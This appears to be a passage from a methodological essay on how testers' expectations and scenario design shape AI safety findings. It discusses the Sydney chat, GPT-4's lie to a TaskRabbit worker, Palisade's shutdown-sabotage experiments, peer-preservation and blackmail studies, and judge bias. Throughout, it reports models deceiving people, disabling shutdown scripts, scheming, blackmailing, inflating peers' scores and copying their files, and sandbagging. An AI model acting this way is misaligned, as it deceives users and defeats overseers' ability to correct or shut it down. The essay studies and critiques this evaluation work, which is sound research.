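In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked for about two hours with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, code-named Sydney internally. Roose introduced Carl Jung's concept of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and asked what Sydney's was like. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. He then asked which destructive acts might appeal to this shadow self. Roose therefore introduced the dark themes, as he acknowledged. The chatbot, however, declared its love for him after a much weaker cue, his statement that he liked and trusted it, and returned to the topic when he tried to change the subject. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and soon limited each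 conversation to five exchanges.

The third case was a formal safety test. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, tested whether the model could acquire resources. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, if it was a robot. ARC had the model reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model came up with the lie, but ARC's own account shows that a researcher had steered it towards TaskRabbit and carried out its steps on the website. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone in pursuit of a task, but much weaker evidence that it would have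 thought of hiring a person.

We can't tell how much the human influenced the model just from who spoke first. Sydney might have talked about breaking its rules without Roose leading it there. Researchers could test this by rewording the leading turn and rerunning the conversation from that point, but these three accounts describe single conversations with systems that have since changed or disappeared.

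### Interviews about a model's own experience

Leading questions are a particular problem when researchers ask a model about its own experience, because nobody knows the right answer. A pharmacist can confirm the mistake if a leading question gets a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. But if a leading question gets a model to say that it is lonely, researchers can measure only how much the answer changed, not whether it became less accurate.

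*Claude and performative uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a standard question about experience. The two models reported having experience in at most 2% of the control conversations, but in 100% of the conversations where a lead-in had first turned the model's attention to itself. The question itself was neutral, so the difference came from the earlier part of the conversation.

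Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, found something similar when it interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025. Anthropic's system card for the model quotes Eleos's finding that the model's stances on consciousness and welfare "shift dramatically with conversational context". By default the model said it was uncertain, but simple differences in prompting could get it to announce that it was a person and had been hiding this, or to dismiss the idea of its own welfare almost entirely.

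Eleos later held 259 interviews with two preliminary versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and found it "significantly less suggestible than Opus 4" on these topics, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's own tests still found it "somewhat swayed" by a leading interviewer.

Those tests resemble an experiment that nobody has run on human red teamers. Anthropic used another Claude model as the interviewer and instructed it to lead the conversation in a positive or negative direction. After each interview, the model under test rated its feelings about some aspect of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The difference between the average ratings in the two kinds of interview measures the interviewer's influence. For Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic reports a difference of 0.85 points and calls the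 model "moderately robust". The difference was substantially larger for models that predate Claude Opus 4.5.

A shift of 0.85 is large compared with the differences that such interviews are supposed to detect. In the ordinary interviews, the average ratings were 4.51 for Mythos 5, 4.43 for Mythos Preview and 4.38 for Claude Opus 4.8, a range of only 0.13. If a researcher interviewed two of these models with a slightly different attitude to each, the attitude could easily account for the difference in their ratings. But the 0.85 is the gap between two interviewers told to lead in opposite directions, so one ordinary interviewer would probably have less effect.

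A single remark about the purpose of the interview can matter as much as the interviewer's attitude. Anthropic asked models to choose between a change that might improve their own situation and a minor benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the change in its own situation 47% of the time when the question was plain. Opening the question with a statement that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team raised the figure to 80%, and a note that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare raised it to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 40% to 45% and then 57%. The models ranked in the same order under every wording, so a comparison between models may hold even when a leading question changes the percentages.

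Anthropic also tested models over several turns, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing various kinds of user in 30 simulated conversations each. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to mirror a user's distress. When a user kept criticising them for a mistake, they first apologised normally, then grew more upset with each turn. In terms of the formula above, these models had a high *k* on their side of the conversation. Mythos Preview and other later models generally stayed calm, so a suspicious tester who keeps accusing them should find less to strengthen the suspicion.

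Long conversations can still change a later model's answers. Anthropic selected three conversations in which Mythos 5 drifted from its usual character during a therapy session conducted by another AI. In one it asked Anthropic to thank it, in another it spoke of wanting a hidden copy of itself that Anthropic didn't oversee, and in the third it pleaded to be kept running. When researchers added the standard interview questions to the end of these conversations, the model rated its situation more negatively than in ordinary interviews. Anthropic chose the transcripts because they were striking, so they show only that this effect can occur. Anthropic rated the model's overall tendency to drift as low.

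A model that resists leading questions may still give inaccurate answers. It may give every interviewer the same answer because its developer trained it to. 82% of Mythos 5's answers mentioned that its view of its situation might be a product of training. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi notes that a later model's resistance to nudging "remained high" but suspects that the model is mainly a very good test taker. He also thinks differing expectations partly explain why users had such different experiences of Opus 4.8, though he offers no measurements.

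Eleos's founder, Robert Long, has defended the interviews while agreeing that they are "a very noisy signal". He told the podcast 80,000 Hours, whose host sits on Eleos's board, that they are an easy place to start and show how a model presents itself, even if they reveal no stable fact about its inner workings. This is a reasonable case for interviews if researchers vary the interviewer's attitude and report how much the answers change.

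### A pattern that appeared without steering

Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, had seen excerpts online in which Claude models drifted into mystical language, and he assumed that someone had steered them there. But when he set up conversations between two copies of Claude with as little leading as possible, the same thing happened, as he and Bowman explained in *Claude Finds God* (2025).

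The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model that opened with prompts like "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

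Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, knew of online transcripts in which Claude models produced dark prophecies in the style of a computer terminal. He wrote prompts meant to bring this out but got almost none of it, while the blissful pattern kept appearing. The other researcher had found his pattern without the steering he expected to need. Neither result is what one would predict if the experimenters' expectations controlled the outcome.

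Telling a model that it has complete freedom, and connecting it to another AI, may still suggest a conversation about what it is like to be an AI. But Claude also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

The most popular explanation is a feedback loop with no human in it. Bowman thinks it roughly right that training gives Claude a slight lean towards warmth and curiosity, which grows as two copies reflect it back at each other. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that if each copy exaggerates what the other has just said, the conversations should become more and more manic, but they wind down into calm and silence. Fish agreed that there are distinct phases. Simple amplification, like the formula for Ana's hostility, doesn't predict them, and Fish said that the causes were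 still unclear.

When the copies could end a conversation at any point, they typically did so after about seven turns, before the mystical phase. The result therefore also depended on the experimenters' decision to keep the conversations going, even though no one had told the models what to talk about.

A conversation with a language model can drift a long way even when the tester's expectations have no influence on it. If a red teamer's fortieth message gets a bizarre reply, the tester's suspicion may have produced it, or the model may tend to reply that way in any long conversation. The tester could check by running several conversations of the same length with neutral user messages and counting how many lead to a similar reply.

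## How a test scenario can suggest the behaviour it looks for

Many safety tests are run without a human tester. A designer writes a scenario in advance, with a job for the model, some files and tools, and a complication that appears partway through. A program then runs the scenario hundreds of times. No tester can grow more suspicious during the conversation, as Ana did. But the designer usually has a hypothesis about what the model will do, and if that hypothesis shapes the scenario, the model receives the same suggestion in every run.

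### Four ways a hypothesis gets into a scenario

Suppose a test designer, Eva, suspects that an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act on its own, would falsify a hospital's waiting times to meet a target. In her first draft, the agent gets the target and the real figures, and truthfully reports that the hospital missed the target. Eva thinks the test was too easy, so she adds that the target matters more than anything else. The agent then asks the manager what to do, so she makes the manager unreachable. She puts the official figures in a file that the agent can edit and mentions that nobody checks it. Finally, she tells the agent to report accurately and to make sure the report shows that the hospital met the target. Now the agent falsifies the figures in half of the runs.

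Each change offers an explanation other than the hidden tendency Eva may think she has uncovered. An agent told that only the target matters may be following instructions. With the manager gone, falsifying the figures may be the only way left to reach the target. The remark about the unchecked file works as a hint, because models learn from stories, and stories rarely mention such a detail unless someone is going to use it. An agent with two conflicting instructions has to break one of them, so the test was certain to produce some kind of breach.

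Some evaluators measure how much emphasising a goal affects a model's behaviour by running a test with and without the emphasis. In Apollo Research's tests, a model's goal was to promote renewable energy around the world. One version added that the model must achieve this in the long term and that "Nothing else matters", while another gave the goal without the emphasis.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

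The longest dispute over a scenario's influence is about whether models resist shutdown. In July 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, reported an experiment in which models solved simple maths problems on a test computer, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down the next time it fetched a problem, leaving the task unfinished. The model could avoid this by editing or disabling the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

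Palisade also explicitly told models to allow themselves to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in every run, but three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged the script anyway. Critics replied that these models had conflicting orders, because they could not both finish the problems and accept a shutdown. Palisade therefore tried four clearer prompts, all of which told the model to accept a shutdown even if the task was unfinished. One presented this as a formal exception to the main task, another put the key words in capitals, and the last added that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the sabotage, but codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to accept it with the task unfinished.

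Other variations gave mixed evidence about the cause. Every model Palisade tested resisted shutdown substantially more when warned that the computer held its only copy and that it would never run again after a shutdown. This fits a drive to survive, but Palisade thought the models probably recognised the warning as fiction, and in fiction a machine facing death usually fights back. Models also disobeyed the instruction to allow shutdown more often when it was moved from the user's message to the developer's, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority. Palisade could not explain this, and neither a survival drive nor confusion about priorities obviously predicts it.

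A reader of Palisade's report suggested that the models were still acting as they had in training, where a program graded them on completing tasks. The reader rewrote the prompt as a marking scheme in which, once a shutdown was imminent, only the shutdown earned points. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and to 1 in 100 for codex-mini. It stayed at 2 or fewer when the reader added a warning like Palisade's that the model would never run again. The result for o3 is the most convincing because the reader had refined the prompt on the other two models. The reader also noticed that codex-mini, a programming model, kept inspecting the files, and suspected that it focused on the shutdown script because this was the only interesting coding problem available.

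### Google DeepMind's reply

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran it on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so a model that tried to save its answers before complying would pass Palisade's test but fail this one. The table gives results from 1,000 runs of each version.

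| Version of the test | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini after the shutdown wipes it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after Gemini submits its answers | 100% |

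Whenever Gemini disobeyed the clear instruction to allow a shutdown, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Palisade's scenario may therefore have looked like a puzzle in which sabotage was the clever solution.

Besides changing the order of priorities, the clarified prompt told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently as its way of accepting the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from this added instruction. The last row of the table doesn't have this problem, because the instructions stayed the same and only the conflict was removed. But a model that resists shutdown in order to finish its work would also comply once the work was done, so that row is evidence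 against a drive to survive for its own sake, but not against sabotage to complete a task.

The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. At 95% confidence, no failures in 500 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. At least in this test, the results rule out a drive to survive that often overrides clear instructions in these three models. The models may still have a mild preference for survival, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, and may still misbehave in a different scenario.

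### What survived the clearer instructions

Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covered more than 100,000 runs on thirteen models and found more resistance. Some models interfered with the shutdown in as many as 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. An explicit instruction is therefore not always enough, though a different wording might have worked, since the strength and clarity of the instruction still affected the results.

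The 97% is also the highest figure across many combinations of model and prompt. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The two readings are compatible because a behaviour can be very common in one model under one prompt and rare nearly everywhere else.

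In a one-week project published by the training organisation BlueDot, a participant ran a small replication with Palisade's own code instead of a reconstruction. Told to accept shutdown even if the task was unfinished, o4-mini bypassed it in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs under the same condition. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never did so in another 100 runs. If the true rate had still been 15%, the chance of that would have been less than one in a million. Google DeepMind's result for this model therefore does not depend on its rebuilt environment or its stricter scoring. The participant changed the developer's instructions, the user's message and the wording of the questions together, so their separate effects are unknown.

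Two teams with different hypotheses wrote clearer instructions for nearly the same test, and each team's instructions fitted its hypothesis. Some resistance remained with Palisade's instructions, but none with Google DeepMind's. The environments don't fully explain the difference, because Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and they worked less well than its own prompts. This looks like an expectancy effect, but no one assigned the hypotheses at random. The Google DeepMind researchers had also read Gemini's reasoning and knew what was confusing it, so they may just have written better instructions.

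A designer who expects confusion and keeps clarifying the prompt until the behaviour disappears can also mislead herself. Google DeepMind tested its wording on two OpenAI models partly to check that it had not tailored the prompt too closely to Gemini. This sensible precaution would be equally useful to a designer trying to make a behaviour appear.

Some readers of Google DeepMind's study thought that "ambiguity" was the wrong focus. One argued that the worrying part was the model's reasoning that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, which led it to try to prevent the shutdown. The reader said that this reasoning would apply to almost any goal, that an explicit order might outweigh it today without removing it, and that no developer can write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that a model can resist shutdown to finish a particular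 task without having learned to preserve itself in general, and that the wish to finish the task was enough to explain the results. The reader answered that a general habit of self-preservation is just the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because both sides predict that models will resist when an unfinished task conflicts with shutdown and comply when the order is clear. They disagree about what will happen as models take on longer tasks. A red teamer's report needs only the narrower conclusion that models can sabotage a shutdown, as Palisade found. The rates Palisade measured depend heavily on wording and are little guide to how often sabotage would happen elsewhere.

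### Prompts that stress the goal

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, April 2026) describes research that Google DeepMind published in March. The research suggested that earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve a goal. Scheming fell to almost nothing when the prompts did not include such language.

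One study gave agents four realistic jobs in which they could secretly act to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. The agents almost never schemed, even when they had the most to gain. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed in 3% of runs of a budgeting task where the figures showed that deleting the agent itself would save the most money. Adding phrases that encouraged independence and determination, taken from earlier safety tests, raised this rate to 91%.

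They also took phrases from the instructions of commercial AI products. Most had little effect, in line with Kahn's report that businesses almost never use the language of the tests. But a phrase from Comet, an AI web browser, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%, and the model cited it to justify deceiving the user. Pushy wording can come from a real product, so evaluators can't dismiss a result just because the prompt contained it.

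The researchers also tested other changes to the version with the Comet phrase. When they removed the threat of deletion, scheming fell from 59% to 3%. This is weak evidence that the scenario was suggesting the behaviour, because a model that wanted to survive would also have no reason to scheme once the threat was gone. Changes that leave the model's incentives alone are more informative. Removing one file-editing tool cut the rate to 7%, but removing every tool raised it to 63%, which is unlikely if the model had a stable plan to survive.

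In some versions of the scenario, agents cheated more when told that the user would read the spreadsheet later, even though this made discovery more likely. Their reasoning suggested that the remark had drawn their attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. A designer who mentions supervision to make a scenario stricter may therefore be pointing out an opportunity to misbehave.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, from a later Google DeepMind project, describes a program that automates this kind of check by rewriting a scenario to find which details produce the bad behaviour. In a similar budget task, removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Calling the agent "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" also contributed to the sabotage. Those words give the agent nothing to gain from sabotage, so they look more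 like a suggestion about what sort of story it is in.

One of the project's researchers pointed out in a discussion of the results that a model so sensitive to particular phrases is itself a problem, because people will never avoid them all. That is a good reason to fix the model, but a scenario full of such phrases still doesn't give a good estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

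### Models that protect other models

Soon after the March study, a team led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley reported a behaviour that seemed to need no such prompting. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models that had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the server that stored it. Doing either task properly would lead to that agent's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the agent by raising its scores, disabling the shutdown or copying its files to another server. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown for a friendly peer in 99.7% of runs.

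Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reported that critics suspected the experiment's design had produced the result and that the models may have recognised a simulation. Song told Kahn that the prompts neither mentioned protecting a peer nor stressed the importance of completing the task. Yujin Potter, another of the researchers, said they had "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation".

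Song's reply is only partly convincing. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the team, reproduces the standard wording from the first study. Every user message ended with a long passage instructing the agent to keep working until it had nothing left to do and stating that it did "not need permission to complete an assigned task". The researchers had added this passage to improve the agent's use of tools, but the follow-up calls it "agency-eliciting" and adds a version without it.

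This passage is much milder than an instruction that nothing else matters. It also stresses completing the assigned task, which in these scenarios meant letting the shutdown happen. If it encouraged peer preservation, it probably did so by making the agent more willing to act on its own initiative. The team also tried the scenarios in two commercial agent programs to make them more realistic, but kept the sentence about not needing permission.

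The scenarios contained other suggestions. The agent's instructions were to read its memory, which described 47 rounds of games with the other agent and gave a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer or 2.1 for a bad one. In the tampering scenario, the company's policy included the name of the file that controlled the shutdown and the setting that would disable it. Nobody told the agent to help its peer, but it had a reason to protect a good peer and information on how to stop the shutdown.

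As a control, the researchers subtracted how often a model inflated scores when the policy did not mention shutdown from their measure of dishonest scoring. This should cancel out ordinary leniency and poor marking. They also found that models protected good peers more than bad ones. That difference is less helpful for explaining the behaviour, because a model that follows the hints in a story would also be more loyal to a friend than to a rival.

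An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated the tests on five of the models, with 50 runs in each condition. Most trends went in the same direction, but effect sizes were less consistent. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different figures when it ran that model again. The provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

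The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The models protected people about as much as other AIs, with no significant difference. The sample could have missed a modest difference, but a strong loyalty among AIs should have been detectable. Either a general reluctance to get anyone dismissed or a tendency to follow the story's hints about friendship would explain the result. To separate these explanations, a designer could leave out the history of friendship and the directions to the switch, and see whether the model still looked for a way to help.

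### "Lessons from a Chimp" and the blackmail study

Before the peer-preservation experiments, a group at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this style of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper compared studies of AI scheming with attempts to teach apes sign language, in which teachers of the chimpanzee Nim had prompted many of the signs they recorded. The group thought the question of scheming was too important to settle with weak evidence, but did not claim that scheming was impossible or that its risks were imaginary.

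Their first complaint was about anecdotes, such as GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker. They wanted researchers who report a striking case to say how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions.

Missing controls were another problem. Summerfield and colleagues cited a study of "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below one's ability, in which researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly and the models did. Any model that follows instructions would be expected to do this, so the result can't show that models hide their abilities for reasons of their own. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is clearly cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, and those could simply be bad moves.

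They also proposed a control for the shutdown experiments. An experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert, gives it information that another is better, and sees whether it wavers. If it does, wavering between finishing a task and accepting a shutdown may also be an ordinary response to mixed instructions that sounds alarming because of the subject. The control would test this explanation, but not how much the behaviour matters, since a model that disables a safety mechanism out of confusion has still disabled it.

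Summerfield and colleagues objected to elaborate scenarios, focusing on Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study. In a fictional company, a model learned from emails that an employee who stood in the way of its goal was having an affair, and it sometimes used this to blackmail him. They pointed out that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching the goal, as Anthropic acknowledged in the study's supplementary material. The study therefore showed that models could blackmail someone, but not how likely they were to do it in a less contrived situation.

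Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the blackmail study, agreed with much of the criticism but thought that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. He considered them critical for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because it is very easy to produce almost any behaviour by asking for it. He thought they matter less for showing that a model is capable of something, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to happen by accident. In his view, they matter least in red teaming, where the aim is to find an exception to a claim such as "this model always follows its developer's rules". Hubinger classed the blackmail study as red teaming and said that Anthropic had presented it prominently as a stress test, not "admitted" it in an appendix.

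This is a strong defence of the study as evidence that the behaviour can occur. If a developer says that a model will never blackmail anyone, a single clear case refutes the claim, however artificial the scenario. But if the claim is that the model won't blackmail anyone on its own initiative, a case in which the instructions pushed it towards blackmail may not be an exception. The comparison with a milder prompt then matters for red teaming too.

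The defence also doesn't apply when others quote the percentage of runs that ended in blackmail as if it were a forecast. Hubinger thought it unfair to blame researchers for every misreading by the press, since they often can't predict which result will attract attention. But researchers can make this misreading harder by also reporting the rate for a version of the scenario without the pressure.

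The blackmail study found more misbehaviour when models wrote that the situation was real than when they wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that they were all playing along with an obvious fiction. But the study did not assign those beliefs, so a model might have called the situation real because it was already taking the story seriously.

### Stress tests and unnoticed expectancy effects

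A deliberate stress test and a scenario biased by its designer's expectations can contain exactly the same words. The difference is whether the designer knows how the added pressure affects the agent. Suppose Eva emphasises the target, removes the manager and points out the unchecked file, and her agent falsifies waiting times in half the runs. She gives the hospital a useful warning by reporting these changes along with the result. But if she thinks the changes only made the scenario more realistic, she will mistakenly conclude, and report, that the agent falsifies records half the time.

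Trying many drafts creates a further problem, even if no draft makes misbehaviour more likely. Suppose Eva writes thirty versions and runs each one 20 times, and the agent's true failure rate is 5% in all of them. The chance that a given version produces at least three failures is about 7.5%, so the chance that at least one of the thirty does is

1 − 0.925³⁰ ≈ 0.90

She will probably find a version with a failure rate of 15% or more, and if she expected failures, she may decide that this is the one that finally works. Running that version again would show how much of the rate was due to luck. It would not correct for changes that really did push the agent towards misbehaving, because they will have the same effect each time she repeats the test.

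In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic's successor to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) openly describe inventing scenarios in which failures would be harmful, running them on models and looking through the transcripts for compelling cases. One scenario gave the model a grievance, a deadline and an easy way to sabotage an experiment. The files recorded that the model had twice objected to the experiment and that the project leader had then restricted the model's right to post. The experiment was about to start with its safety checks off, and the program would load a substitute file without checking it.

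Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn readers not to use the figures to rank models. A low rate might mean only that they had not found the version most likely to make that model interfere secretly. Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the experiment secretly, even though they had refined the scenario against it.

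Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but newer models may recognise such a well-known scenario. A new scenario with the same kind of pressure would be a better test of the improvement.

None of this research compared designers who held different beliefs about a model, so it doesn't show how often a designer's hypothesis shapes a scenario without the designer noticing. Researchers could study this by asking several teams to write scenarios that test for the same behaviour, telling half the teams that earlier models had shown it and the other half that earlier models had not, and running every scenario on the same model.

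Designers can also try to leave the suggestions out. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research software. In one task, the model reviewed changes that included an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming. A model that wanted to escape detection could have found an excuse to reverse the upgrade, but the task gave it no other reason to do so. The researchers also planted no weaknesses for it to exploit.

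The Gemini models did not scheme in these tasks without prompting. They sometimes schemed when Krakovna and colleagues gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed or more aware of their situation. The models rarely suspected a test, and when they did, it was usually because of one of these added prompts, not the coding task.

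## How expectation enters scoring and reporting

After a test has run hundreds of times, somebody has to turn the transcripts into a result. They must decide which answers count as failures, who or what scores them, what counts as one attempt, and which transcripts to publish. Beliefs about the model can affect all of these decisions, even though the model has finished answering.

### Ambiguous answers

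Most answers are easy to score, but some are vague enough that Ana might count them as failures and Ben as passes. Unless a written rule covers such answers, both can defend their verdicts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of jailbreaks seldom define success clearly, and that some of the prompts these studies use are questionable. One study used ten prompts written to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, and reported attack success rates above 80% in this category. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the prompts would clearly violate the policy in one case, possibly in seven, and not in the other two.

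*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, an article about animal behaviour research, lists four conditions that make observations prone to bias: the thing being measured is poorly defined, the subject is hard to perceive, the scoring needs judgement, or the observer has an interest in the result. A red-team transcript is easy to perceive because the scorer can reread it, but the other three conditions are common in red teaming.

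### How a few wrong calls change a rate

Scorers make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a scorer counts as failures, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that the scorer wrongly counts as failures. Together they determine the rate that a test will report on average:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

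If a model truly fails in 5% of conversations, and a scorer catches 90% of the failures but also flags 2% of the acceptable answers, the observed failure rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.4%. A more suspicious scorer who catches the same share of failures but flags 6% of the acceptable answers will report 10.2%. The table also includes a trusting scorer who misses half the failures.

| Scorer | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged answers that are real failures |
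|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 2% | 6.4% | 70% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 6% | 10.2% | 44% |
| Trusting | 50% | 2% | 4.4% | 57% |

False positives affect the observed rate more than missed failures do because the model gives 19 acceptable answers for every failure. Each extra point on the false-positive rate adds 0.95 points to the observed rate, while each point of lost sensitivity removes only 0.05. The trusting scorer misses far more of the failures that the developer needs to fix than the neutral scorer does, yet its observed rate of 4.4% is closer to the true rate than the neutral scorer's 6.4%.

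If the neutral and suspicious scorers differ only in those extra false positives, they will agree on 96% of the answers. Red-team organisers who check that two scorers usually agree could still get a rate more than 50% higher from one than from the other.

### Choosing the scorer

Scorers can disagree by much more than this even when they have no expectations about the model. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that sends a model batches of attacks and scores the replies, mostly by looking for set words and patterns. They used it to run 25 categories of attack on three models, and had a language model, Grok-4.1, rescore the roughly 23,000 replies. Grok and Garak disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

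A third model, GPT-5.2, then checked the replies in those 22 categories. It agreed with Grok 89% of the time and with Garak's own scoring 72% of the time, though Garak did better in four categories. Two language models may make the same mistakes, but GPT-5.2 also agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of a sample of 200 replies.

Erez and colleagues report that scores can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the evaluator. They took the share of replies in a category on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and used it as the margin on either side of the success rate. The figure is a worst case, because the rate would move by the full 33 points only if every disagreement went in the same direction. Uncertainty was greatest for attacks where the scorer had to tell partial from full compliance, and it was similar for all three models.

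In other comparisons, the effect of changing the scorer did depend on the model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, applied two popular judges to more than five million replies. The attack success rates they gave differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. The gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

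Comparing models is risky even with a single judge. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same kind of probability and both measure it accurately. In one of their examples, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the average failure rates it reports are 46% and 60%, because it misses more failures from the first system and raises more false alarms about the second.

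Something similar could happen with a real judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge answers to harmful requests. The judges labelled as "unsafe" 9% to 14% of the answers written to be safe and helpful, but at most 1.3% of the plain refusals. A model that handles a risky question well could therefore score worse than one that refuses to discuss it.

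Scorer error becomes observer bias when people choose a scorer, or decide which scores to check, because of what they expected to find. Suppose two teams each receive the neutral scorer's results for the same 1,000 answers. The scorer flagged 64 answers as failures, including 19 that are acceptable, and missed five of the 50 real failures. The first team expected a safe model, so it rereads the 64 flagged answers, removes the 19 mistakes and reports a failure rate of 4.5%. The second team expected an unsafe model, so it rereads the other 936, adds the five missed failures and reports 6.9%. Both teams' corrections were right, but their rates differ because each team looked only for the kind of mistake it suspected.

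### When the scorer knows where an answer came from

To show that a belief changes scoring, an experiment has to keep the answer the same and vary what the scorer knows about it. Several recent experiments have done this, mostly with language models as the scorers.

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues is the closest to red teaming. Their judges scored 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe, first with neutral instructions and then with one added sentence about the consequences. Depending on the version, the tested model would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

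The effect was most consistent for answers that were subtly harmful, such as an account of dangerous chemical reactions that left out the safety advice. On 150 such answers to prompts from HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests, each of the three added sentences made all three judges more lenient. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, labelling 33.1% of the answers unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. For overtly harmful answers the changes were mostly smaller, and in a few cases the judge became stricter.

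Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's written explanations for any mention of the consequences and found none. Someone checking the judge's reasoning would have seen no sign that the added sentence mattered.

The overall test of significance is weaker than it looks. The 58 of 72 comparisons counted as lenient included cases with no change, and the comparisons were not independent because each judge's three conditions shared the same neutral scores. The consistent results for ambiguous answers are more convincing. The experiment shows that context can bias safety scoring, but it doesn't directly test expectation, because the sentence given to the judge described what was at stake for the model, not how the model was likely to behave.

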